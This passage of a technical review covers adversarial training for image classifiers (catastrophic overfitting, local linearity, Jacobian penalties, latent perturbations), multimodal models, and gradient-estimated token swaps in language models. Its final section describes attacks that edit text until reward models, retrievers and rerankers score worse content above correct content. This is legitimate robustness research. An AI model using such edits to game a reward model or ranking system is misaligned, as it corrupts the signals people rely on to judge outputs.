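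They also found that the loss curves most sharply in roughly the direction an attack follows. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Measuring the linearisation error with random noise will therefore tend to underestimate it for attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

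Adversarial training with FGSM relies on the linear estimate of the loss at every training step. If the loss is far from linear within the perturbation budget, FGSM may find perturbations much weaker than the worst ones, and the network may learn to resist only those weaker perturbations. FGSM training often works for a while, but then the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

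Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured local linearity with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy within the budget. It equals 1 if the gradient's direction is constant. Around epoch 23, three things happened together:

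| Test-set measurement | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level FGSM reached. The linear estimate was therefore good enough for training until changes in the network made the estimate useless.

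The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. On a clean image, most of its outputs were negative, so the ReLU switched them off. Small random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient's direction almost completely. Removing this filter raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deeper networks.

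Starting FGSM from a random point in the ball delays the problem. On average, a random start shortens the final perturbation, which makes the linear estimate more accurate, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it helps for this reason rather than because of the randomness itself. They tested this by shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start. With training stopped before the collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full-length FGSM. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

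The collapsed network's loss is far from linear along the FGSM direction. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the FGSM step and found that accuracy dropped sharply at some lengths, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255. The network had learned to handle steps of the length used in training but failed at some shorter ones.

Gradients can give a short warning of catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues compute the cosine between two gradients that training already computes, the one used to build the attack and the one at the attacked image. In one run, this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD around batch 3,825. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the direction of the training attack with that of PGD.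 The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD collapsed. Checks made only once per epoch gave no reliable warning.

Pan also tested why training does not correct the problem. As the weights moved from a running average of their recent values to their collapsed values, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Minimizing the FGSM loss therefore does almost nothing to return the weights to their robust values. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% during the 100 batches in which accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops. It works with a training method designed to keep that average robust, but not with ordinary FGSM training.

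### Training for local linearity

If the collapse comes from a loss of local linearity, penalising nonlinearity should prevent it. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure nonlinearity with the largest error of the linear estimate within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|

where the maximum covers every allowed δ. On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for networks trained against one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 for networks trained against four or more. By the triangle inequality, no allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓL| + γ. Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularisation adds both terms to the training loss.

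Their networks lost less accuracy than a comparable adversarially trained network when the attack became stronger. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, their accuracy fell from 54.24% under a weak attack to 51.13% under the strongest one, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.76% to 48.79%. The weak attack had made the adversarially trained network look more robust than it was. On ImageNet, their training was five times faster than adversarial training and gave 47% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255.

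Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the change in the gradient over a short step:

‖∇ₓL(x + hv) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where v is a direction in which the loss curves strongly and h is the step length. The step must be long enough to cross some kinks. In a ReLU network, the second derivative of the class scores is zero almost everywhere, so an infinitesimal step would miss most of the nonlinearity. A ResNet-18 trained with this penalty, and without adversarial examples, was 36.3% accurate under PGD at 8/255. The corresponding figures were 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. This suggests that reducing curvature does make a network more robust, although it doesn't account for the whole benefit of adversarial training.

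Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the loss. Neither this penalty nor the FGSM step depends on the gradient's length. For example, if the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the penalty is zero and FGSM takes the same step, but the linear estimate of the change in loss is wrong. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255, but it made FGSM training about three times slower because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

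Directly aligning gradients may be unnecessary. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead aligned the class scores of an image and its noisy copy, which halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then dropped the alignment term and found that adding noise to the training images also prevented the collapse.

All these methods act on the loss, which depends on the features only through the head. Suppose the feature map turns x into (x, x²) and the head uses only the first feature. The loss can then be linear in x, but the linear estimate at x = 0 misses every change in the second feature. Adversarial training or a linearity penalty may therefore make the linear estimate more accurate for the features that affect the current loss and do little for the others. This matters for latent adversarial training because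 the head changes during training and may start to use features it had ignored.

### Perturbation directions from the activation pattern

Researchers have also tried to exploit local linearity to avoid searching for attacks during training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, find sensitive directions from the activations that the network computes in an ordinary forward pass. If z is the vector entering a ReLU layer, they write the layer's output as

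ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector along the negative part of z. For z = (3, −4), v is (0, −1) and the formula gives (3, 0), as it should. The name of the method comes from the related matrix I − 2vvᵀ, a Householder reflection, which turns z into its absolute value.

Substituting this formula for every ReLU splits the network into two parts. One is the product of all the weight matrices, which is the same for every input. The other depends on the input but responds to at most one independent input direction per ReLU layer. In Johnson and Rim's MNIST network, that is at most seven directions in a 784-dimensional input space.

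The formula is exact for the z that determines v, but not always for nearby vectors. If z = (−4, −3), then v = (−0.8, −0.6) and the formula correctly gives (0, 0). With the same v, it maps (−4, −2) to (−0.48, 0.64), although both units are still off and the true output is (0, 0). The Jacobian would give the right answer here, so the expansion can be less accurate than the linear estimate even before any unit switches.

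Even so, the seven directions account for much of the attacks' success. At an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the image's norm, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When Johnson and Rim removed the seven directions from its perturbations, the success rate fell to 9.20%, compared with 25.42% when they removed seven random directions. Moving along the seven directions themselves succeeded on 7.79% of images, even with steps up to three times the budget.

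This training method perturbs the network's output instead of its input. For each ReLU layer, it takes the change the ReLU made, ReLU(z) − z, and passes it through the remaining layers with the activations left out. It then adds a random multiple of the result to the class scores and penalises the network if this would change its prediction. This takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps and makes training 8.7 times faster than with 40-step PGD.

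The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Each attack budget is a fraction of the image's ℓ2 norm, and all three defended networks were trained with a setting of 0.075.

| Budget | No defence | Householder expansion | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
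| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim report that their method matches 3-step training up to a budget of 0.020 and 40-step training up to 0.012. But these small budgets barely test a defence, since at 0.020 the undefended network is only 0.39 points behind the best defended one. At 0.100, which is a more informative test, the method recovers 17 of the 22 points that 40-step training gains over no defence.

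Johnson and Rim attribute the widening gap at larger budgets to the expansion's reliance on the activation pattern of the unaltered image. The expansion stops describing the network once a perturbation crosses many activation boundaries, while PGD recomputes the gradient as it crosses them. The accuracy figures are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. The seven directions also ignore the image's label, so they show where the output is sensitive but not which way the nearest wrong class lies. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and don't claim that the usable range of budgets carries over to larger images.

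### Testing a given network

The results above vary with the network, layer, budget and perturbation direction, so researchers who rely on the linear estimate should measure its error in their own setting. We first choose some images and, for each one, several perturbations δ at the full budget. These should include both PGD and random perturbations, because networks tend to be less linear along attack directions.

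For each δ, we compute Jδ with a Jacobian-vector product. This operation in automatic differentiation carries a change in the input forward through the layers. We then scale δ by a factor t, from a small fraction up to 1, and run the feature map on x + tδ to get the induced change Δz. The linear estimate at each scale is simply tJδ. The relative error is

‖Δz − tJδ‖ / ‖tJδ‖

We also record the angle between Δz and tJδ. If the features move in the predicted direction but only half as far, the relative error is 50% and the angle is zero. This error in length matters less to an analysis that uses only the direction. If the relative error r is below 1, the angle is at most arcsin r, which is 30 degrees for an error of 50%.

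Applied to Parr and Howard's pair of functions at x = (1, 1), with equal changes to both inputs, the test gives:

| Change to each input | Relative error | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 0.5° |
| 0.05 | 12.0% | 2.7° |
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 5.5° |

For a smooth function, the relative error grows roughly in proportion to the budget. In a ReLU network, it stays at zero until the first unit switches and may then rise abruptly. If the error rises again as the budget becomes very small, rounding is the likely cause, because the test subtracts two nearly equal feature vectors. We should therefore use at least 32-bit numbers. We should also switch off dropout and fix the batch normalisation statistics, so that only the perturbation changes the features.

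The linear estimate can have a small average error but a large error in some directions. To look for the worst case, we can adapt Qin and colleagues' search, which used 50 steps of PGD to find the perturbation with the largest linearisation error in the loss. For features, we would instead maximise ‖g(x + δ) − g(x) − Jδ‖. The search may miss the worst perturbation, so the error it finds is a lower bound on the largest error.

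If only the effect on the loss matters, we can compare ∇_zL·Δz with ∇_zL·Jδ, where ∇_zL is the gradient at the original features. This comparison ignores feature errors that don't affect the loss to first order. If the head will change during training, we also need the full relative error.

None of these measurements tells us whether an input can produce a chosen feature perturbation η. For that we need the pre-image residual:

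min ‖g(x + δ) − g(x) − η‖ / ‖η‖

where the minimum covers every δ within the input budget. We can search for it with PGD from several starting points. A residual of 0 means that η is reachable, and a residual of 1 means that the search found nothing better than leaving the image unchanged. Sabour and colleagues' distance ratio is this residual for an η that leads from the source's features to the guide's.

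Even a small residual may matter if the head is sensitive to the missing part of η. We should also compare the loss at the image we found with the loss at z + η. If the feature perturbation raises the loss much more than the image does, the image does not reproduce the attack.

A large residual could mean that η is unreachable or that the search failed. To check the search, we can pick an allowed perturbation δ₀ at random and set η = g(x + δ₀) − g(x), which is reachable by construction. We then run the search without giving it δ₀. If it leaves a large residual, it is too weak for us to determine whether other feature perturbations are reachable. Random perturbations may be easier to recover than attacks, so we should repeat this check with a δ₀ found by PGD.

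## Training image classifiers on feature perturbations

Adversarial training can perturb either the input or the features:

Input version: minimise the average of max L(h(g(x + δ))) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Feature version: minimise the average of max L(h(g(x) + η)) over ‖η‖ ≤ ρ

In the feature version, g sees only unaltered images, and nothing checks whether any image could produce η.

### The two penalties

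For small perturbation budgets, we can replace the loss with its linear estimate. An input perturbation δ then raises the loss by (Jᵀ∇_zL)·δ, and a feature perturbation η raises it by ∇_zL·η.

The largest possible value of a·δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is ε‖a‖\_\*, where ‖a‖\_\* is called the dual norm of a. For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is the ordinary length of a. For an ℓ∞ budget, it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. If the gradient is (3, −4), an ℓ2 attack raises the loss by 5ε and an ℓ∞ attack raises it by 7ε. The attacked losses are therefore approximately

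L + ε‖Jᵀ∇_zL‖\_\* and L + ρ‖∇_zL‖\_\*

To first order, both kinds of adversarial training penalise a gradient, but J appears only in the input version.

Training on feature perturbations without accounting for J may protect against changes in the wrong features. In the two-feature example, J has singular values 2 and 0.1, and the head computes z₁ + 5z₂. If we treat this score as the loss and use ℓ2 budgets, the feature penalty is ρ√(1² + 5²), and a small cut to the head's second weight lowers it five times as much as an equal cut to the first. The input penalty is ε√(2² + 0.5²), and a small cut to the first weight lowers it 80 times as much as an equal cut to the second. Training with the feature penalty therefore mostly protects against changes in the second feature, which input changes barely affect.

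The feature penalty also does not directly limit J. It depends on the features at x but not on how quickly they change around x, so training can lower the penalty while J grows. Scaling up all the features has this effect, as in the rescaling argument.

For ℓ2 budgets, we can prevent this by setting ρ = ε‖J‖. Since ‖Jᵀ∇_zL‖ is at most ‖J‖‖∇_zL‖, the feature penalty is then never smaller than the input penalty. If ρ is fixed instead, this guarantee no longer holds once ‖J‖ exceeds ρ/ε.

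Both penalties describe only small perturbations. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how small they must be for seven image encoders, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They increased the size of random perturbations until the mean squared length of the feature change differed from the linear estimate by about 10%, or the average cosine between the actual and estimated changes fell below 0.9. The median size at which this happened ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels across the encoders. One grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range, so an FGSM perturbation at the usual budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by eight grey levels.

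Along the direction that J stretches most, at least 90% of the images reached the limit at a perturbation smaller than 0.1 grey levels. The features moved less in this direction than J predicted, so ‖J‖ overstates how far a realistic attack can move them. These seven encoders were not adversarially trained, and adversarial training can make a network much more linear.

### Penalising the Jacobian directly

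Jacobian regularisation penalises the network's sensitivity without searching for an attack. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, add the term

λ‖J_f‖_F

to the loss, where J_f is the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the input. The Frobenius norm ‖J_f‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. J_f is the head's Jacobian times J, so the penalty covers both parts of the network.

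If the correct class leads by a margin m, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label has, to first order, a length of at least m/(√2‖J_f‖_F). This bound resembles the Lipschitz certificate but uses the Jacobian at a single point, so it doesn't guarantee that every smaller perturbation leaves the label unchanged.

Jakubovitz and Giryes first trained the network normally, then continued training with the penalty, which adds one backward pass per step. They tested the trained network with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the class boundaries and moves towards the nearest one. The table gives the average size of the perturbation DeepFool needed on CIFAR-10, as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm.

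| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Both | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The adversarial training in this comparison had almost no effect, so it was a weak baseline. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested FGSM and an attack that changes only a few pixels, but not PGD. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) lists Jacobian regularisation among the defences less effective than PGD training.

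Too strong a penalty can reduce both accuracy and robustness. When Jakubovitz and Giryes raised λ from 2 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.30% to 81.46%, and the perturbation DeepFool needed to change the network's prediction shrank from 4.83% to 4.60%. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) combines PGD training with a Jacobian penalty and also finds that forcing the Jacobian to zero worsens the classifier's performance.

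Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalising only the Jacobian of an earlier layer's features, written J in this report. On MNIST, DeepFool needed a perturbation of 34.24% of the image's norm with the penalty on the class scores, 28.16% with the penalty one layer earlier, 23.19% with it two layers earlier, and 20.67% with no defence. They suggest that the later layers, which the penalty did not cover, adjusted their weights to compensate. Feature training has the opposite weakness because it constrains the head but not J.

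A more recent paper, *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025), penalises a different norm, the length of the Jacobian's longest row. This limits how far any single output can move. For Parr and Howard's Jacobian, with rows (6, 3) and (2, 8), this norm is about 8.2, while the Frobenius norm is about 10.6. The squared row lengths are the diagonal entries of JJᵀ, which Tsyganov and colleagues estimate by multiplying random vectors of 1s and −1s by Jᵀ and then J. They report that image classifiers generalise better with this penalty than with earlier Jacobian penalties.

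### Layerwise adversarial training

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, perturb many layers at once, mainly to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Their method reuses gradients from the previous batch of training images:

1. During the backward pass, each convolutional block stores the sign of the loss gradient at its activations.
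2. During the next forward pass, each block adds ε times the stored signs to the activations of the new batch.
3. The backward pass updates the weights and replaces the stored signs.

The method scales ε at each layer by the range of the gradients there. It adds very little training time because the gradients are already available. It applies no perturbations at test time.

Each feature perturbation comes from a different image, usually of another class, so there is no reason to expect that a small change to the current image could produce it. Adding these perturbations at every layer with ε = 0.2 still cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 92.4% to 14.19%, while FGSM on the input cut it to 33.85%. When Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa applied the previous batch's gradients only to the input, accuracy barely fell.

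Training on these perturbations raised accuracy on unaltered images from 91.53% to 94.1% for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet on ImageNet. The next table shows how CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways performed under FGSM attacks on the input.

| Training | Unaltered | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
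| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| FGSM on intermediate layers | 90.9% | 87.79% | 79.65% | 69.92% |
| Previous batch's gradients on intermediate layers | 91.2% | 87.95% | 79.11% | 68.37% |

Feature training also protected against these input attacks. It was slightly better than input training at the smallest budget, but almost nine points worse at the largest. However, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa tested only FGSM, so these figures don't rule out catastrophic overfitting.

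In a small network with two hidden layers, FGSM training on the input strongly reduced all singular values of the Jacobian J, including the largest, while layerwise training strongly reduced only the smaller ones. This fits the comparison of penalties, since only the input penalty contains J and so directly discourages large singular values.

### Fine-tuning robust networks on latent perturbations

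In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on PGD input attacks still made many errors when their hidden layers were slightly perturbed. To address this, they fine-tuned the networks on input and feature attacks together, a method they named latent adversarial training.

This method sets the feature budget ρ from real attacks. For each batch, it runs PGD on the images, measures the largest change to any feature at the chosen layer, and makes ρ proportional to the average of these changes. Unlike a fixed ρ, this budget grows if J or the scale of the features grows. But the allowed feature perturbations still form a box with the same width for every feature, and many points in it may be unreachable.

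A second PGD attack then searches this box for the worst η. The training loss is

ω · L(h(g(x + δ))) + (1 − ω) · L(h(g(x) + η))

with ω = 0.2 in the best CIFAR-10 runs, so the feature attack received 80% of the weight. Fine-tuning took between one and five epochs. The table compares the results with the same amount of further training on input attacks alone. The attack is 100-step PGD on the input, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

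| Dataset | Layer perturbed | Unaltered: input only | Unaltered: latent | Attacked: input only | Attacked: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 87.27% | 87.80% | 46.19% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 60.38% | 60.94% | 22.21% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 10 | 91.88% | 91.65% | 53.52% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 7 | 91.83% | 89.86% | 16.04% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.40% | 98.38% | 92.92% | 93.31% |

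Random noise at the same layer gave almost no improvement, so the direction of the feature perturbation mattered. A single FGSM step on the CIFAR-10 features was also much less effective than PGD and gave 48.83% accuracy under attack.

A stronger attack later reduced the CIFAR-10 result. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They retested published defences at 8/255:

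| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered | Originally reported under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues, latent training | 87.80% | 53.04% | 49.12% |
| Mądry and colleagues, input training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, input training | 87.03% | 53.29% | 49.25% |

The lead over Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 6.0 to 5.1 points, so the improvement was not just an artefact of weak testing. But Engstrom and colleagues' network, trained without feature perturbations, was just as robust. The three networks may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of latent training.

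Kumari and colleagues also tried to exploit the weak hidden layers with an input attack. Their attack finds a damaging feature perturbation, searches for pixel changes that produce it, and repeats both steps. On CIFAR-10 it left the PGD-trained network with 47.46% accuracy, compared with 47.41% for ordinary ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. Targeting the hidden layers therefore made almost no difference, which suggests that the allowed pixel changes could not produce most of the damaging feature perturbations. The search may also have missed some that they could produce.

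### Latent perturbations for single-step training

Park and Lee use feature perturbations to make FGSM training reliable at little extra cost. One backward pass from the loss to the input also gives the gradient at every layer on the way. Their method, SLAT, takes an FGSM step at the input and at selected hidden layers:

η_k = ρ_k · sign(∇_kL)

where ∇_kL is the loss gradient at layer k, and layer 0 is the input. A second forward pass adds each η_k when it reaches that layer, and training lowers the resulting loss.

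To analyse the combined effect, Park and Lee add up what all the perturbations do to the last hidden layer. Let A_k be the Jacobian of that layer's features with respect to those of layer k. Applying Taylor's theorem layer by layer gives the accumulated perturbation

η̂ = Σ A_kη_k + higher-order terms

If the method perturbs only the input and the last hidden layer, for example, this is Jδ + η. To first order, η̂ raises the loss by its inner product with the gradient at the last hidden layer, which we can call ∇_lastL. By the chain rule, A_kᵀ∇_lastL = ∇_kL, so the increase is

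Σ (A_kᵀ∇_lastL)·η_k = Σ ∇_kL·η_k = Σ ρ_k‖∇_kL‖₁

The last step holds because multiplying each gradient entry by its sign gives its absolute value. SLAT therefore adds an implicit ℓ1 penalty on the gradient at each perturbed layer. The input is one of these layers, so the sum includes the input penalty ε‖Jᵀ∇_zL‖₁ and still depends on J.

Park and Lee argue that smaller gradients also make the loss more linear. They approximate the matrix of second derivatives by ∇L∇Lᵀ, so the second-order term becomes (∇L·η)², which shrinks with the gradient. This approximation can fail. For example, the function 5z² has a gradient of zero at z = 0, so the approximation gives a second derivative of zero, but the true value is 10. In their experiments, though, SLAT produced smaller gradients at the perturbed layers and a nearly linear loss along the attack direction.

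A Wide ResNet-28-10 was trained with perturbations at the input and at the ends of its first two groups of layers, using a budget of 8/255 at each of the three points. It was then tested on input attacks of the same size. PGD used 50 steps and ten starting points.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
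| CIFAR-10, SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 104.6 |
| CIFAR-10, GradAlign | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 297.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383.2 |
| CIFAR-100, SLAT | 59.56% | 26.26% | 23.02% | 101.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 7-step PGD | 59.59% | 29.58% | 26.00% | 392.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SLAT | 48.77% | 20.21% | 16.38% | 785.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-step PGD | 48.92% | 23.05% | 18.78% | 3,098.3 |

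SLAT, which adds feature perturbations to FGSM training, prevented catastrophic overfitting, and the improvement held under AutoAttack. It was still 2.4 to 4 points less robust than PGD training under that attack, but training took about a quarter of the time.

Robustness depended heavily on which layers were perturbed. When Park and Lee moved the hidden perturbations to the third and fourth groups and kept the one at the input, accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Perturbing all four groups gave 47.3%, about the same as perturbing only the first two. A likely reason is that the gradient at an early layer includes the Jacobian of almost the whole network, while a late perturbation constrains only the last few layers. Park and Lee leave the theory to future work. Kumari and colleagues got their best results from a deeper layer, but their networks had already been trained with PGD and continued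 to train on PGD inputs.

Training without input attacks gave less protection against other types of attack. The feature training that Xu and colleagues tried had little effect on PGD. It reduced the success rate of a colour-shifting attack by 13% but did little against other attacks.

### Multimodal models

Models that combine video, audio and text give researchers another reason to perturb features. Each type of input has its own format and limits, and some datasets supply only precomputed features. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, therefore attack the encoded features of every modality in the same way. For modality m, with features z_m, the budget is proportional to λ‖z_m‖, so to first order an attack on that modality raises the loss in proportion to

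λ‖z_m‖‖∇_mL‖

where ∇_mL is the loss gradient at z_m. Rescaling the features and compensating in the head leaves this product unchanged, so the measure avoids the scale problem of a fixed ρ.

The VARMAT training method adds a penalty of β‖∇_mL‖ for each modality to existing forms of FGSM training on features. The penalty leaves out ‖z_m‖ because training could otherwise shrink the features towards zero, which would also shrink the attack's budget. On CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset with video, audio and text, VARMAT raised accuracy under feature PGD at λ = 0.5 from 55.76% to 68.49%. Accuracy on unaltered data rose slightly, from 78.83% to 79.15%. On AVMNIST, which combines images and audio, the largest gain under feature PGD was from 0.35% to 11.08%, but accuracy on unaltered data fell from 67.72% to 62.16%.

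Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the full product ‖z_m‖‖∇_mL‖ as the penalty, and attacked the inputs of both kinds of network. The table gives accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under PGD, with λ = 0.5 for feature attacks and 0.1 for input attacks. Each row uses a different version of FGSM training.

| Base method | Product penalty: feature attack | Product penalty: input attack | VARMAT: feature attack | VARMAT: input attack |
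|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83% | 7.15% | 68.49% | 9.58% |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52% | 29.51% | 68.58% | 50.03% |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31% | 13.74% | 67.46% | 39.33% |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80% | 2.76% | 65.58% | 53.67% |

The product penalty gave the better result under every feature attack but the worse result under every input attack. Even among the VARMAT networks, accuracy varied by only three points under feature attacks but ranged from 9.58% to 53.67% under input attacks. Anyone choosing a network by its robustness to feature attacks would have picked one that was highly vulnerable to input attacks.

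The two values of λ are not comparable, and the input attack could produce values outside a modality's natural range. Zhang and colleagues also give no input-attack results for networks trained without either penalty. Their results therefore establish gains only against feature attacks.

Robustness may not carry over between modalities either. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, with reinforcement learning while an adversary perturbed the vectors that represent the instruction. This made the model more robust to reworded instructions, but making it robust to altered images required perturbing the images during training.

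## Language models, where the input is discrete

A language model converts each input token to a vector, called its embedding, using a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. An attacker can replace a token with another but can't change it slightly, so the features have no Jacobian with respect to the text.

The layers above the embedding table are differentiable, so if we treat the embeddings as the input x, J exists and the first-order argument works as before. But most points in embedding space don't correspond to any text. BERT-tiny, a small language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token texts. Their embeddings are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a perturbation chosen from a ball will almost never produce exactly one of them.

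Digital images are discrete too, since an 8-bit colour value has 256 levels, but these levels are close together compared with the usual perturbation budgets. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each value, and rounding to the nearest level changes the value by at most 0.5/255. In text, the distance from one token to the next can be much larger than the whole perturbation.

### Estimating the effect of a token swap

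Suppose we want to know how the loss ℓ changes if we replace token a with token b. Let e_a and e_b be their embeddings, and let ∇ℓ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. With the other tokens fixed, Taylor's theorem gives

ℓ(e_a + δ) ≈ ℓ(e_a) + δ·∇ℓ

A real swap has to move the embedding all the way from e_a to e_b, so δ = e_b − e_a. The estimated change in the loss is therefore

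(e_b − e_a)·∇ℓ

We can compute this estimate for every possible single-token swap from one forward and one backward pass. The backward pass gives ∇ℓ at every position, and multiplying the embedding table by ∇ℓ gives e_b·∇ℓ for every token b in the vocabulary. With BERT-tiny's vocabulary, a text of 20 tokens has 610,420 possible single swaps, and testing them directly would take a forward pass for each.

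The linear estimate can be far off because the length of a token swap is fixed at the distance between the two embeddings, e_a and e_b. PGD, by contrast, keeps its linear estimates accurate by taking small steps. For a smooth network, the error for a swap can be as large as (β/2)‖e_b − e_a‖², where β is the curvature constant of the loss.

For example, suppose embeddings have two entries, the loss is ℓ(e) = 2e₁ − e₁² + e₂, and the current token's embedding is (0, 0). The gradient there is (2, 1).

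| Replacement token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| c | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| d | (0.2, 1) | 1.4 | 1.36 |

The estimate ranks b first, but swapping to b has no effect on the loss. Running the network on all three shows that c raises the loss most. Attacks therefore use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then choose from it with real forward passes. They still miss any good swap that the estimate ranked too low to make the list.

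In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) provide some evidence on the quality of the shortlist. They attacked retrievers and rerankers, which search engines use to find and order passages, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. The attacks edited an irrelevant passage or a worse answer until it outscored the right one. At each step, the model under attack scored 256 edited candidates. One attack used that model's gradient to propose swaps. Another used a masked language model, which suggests words that fit the context and doesn't need the gradient.

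| Model under attack | Average edits, gradient-guided swaps | Average edits, context-guided swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 16.2 | 33.9 |
| Reranker | 61.8 | 87.6 |
| Reward model | 93.8 | 48.6 |

The gradient gave the better shortlist for the retriever and the reranker, but for the reward model the gradient-based method needed almost twice as many edits as one that ignored the gradient. The two methods also draw on different candidate words, so the comparison does not measure the linearisation error alone.

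### Distances between real tokens

Researchers who perturb embeddings usually choose budgets much smaller than the distance between tokens. Zhang and colleagues, whose certificates for GPT-2's attention add an error term to the linear estimate, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each token's embedding in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. Their budgets were 0.001 to 0.002, so even the larger one would have to be 15 times as large to span the smallest distance and 53 times as large to span the median.

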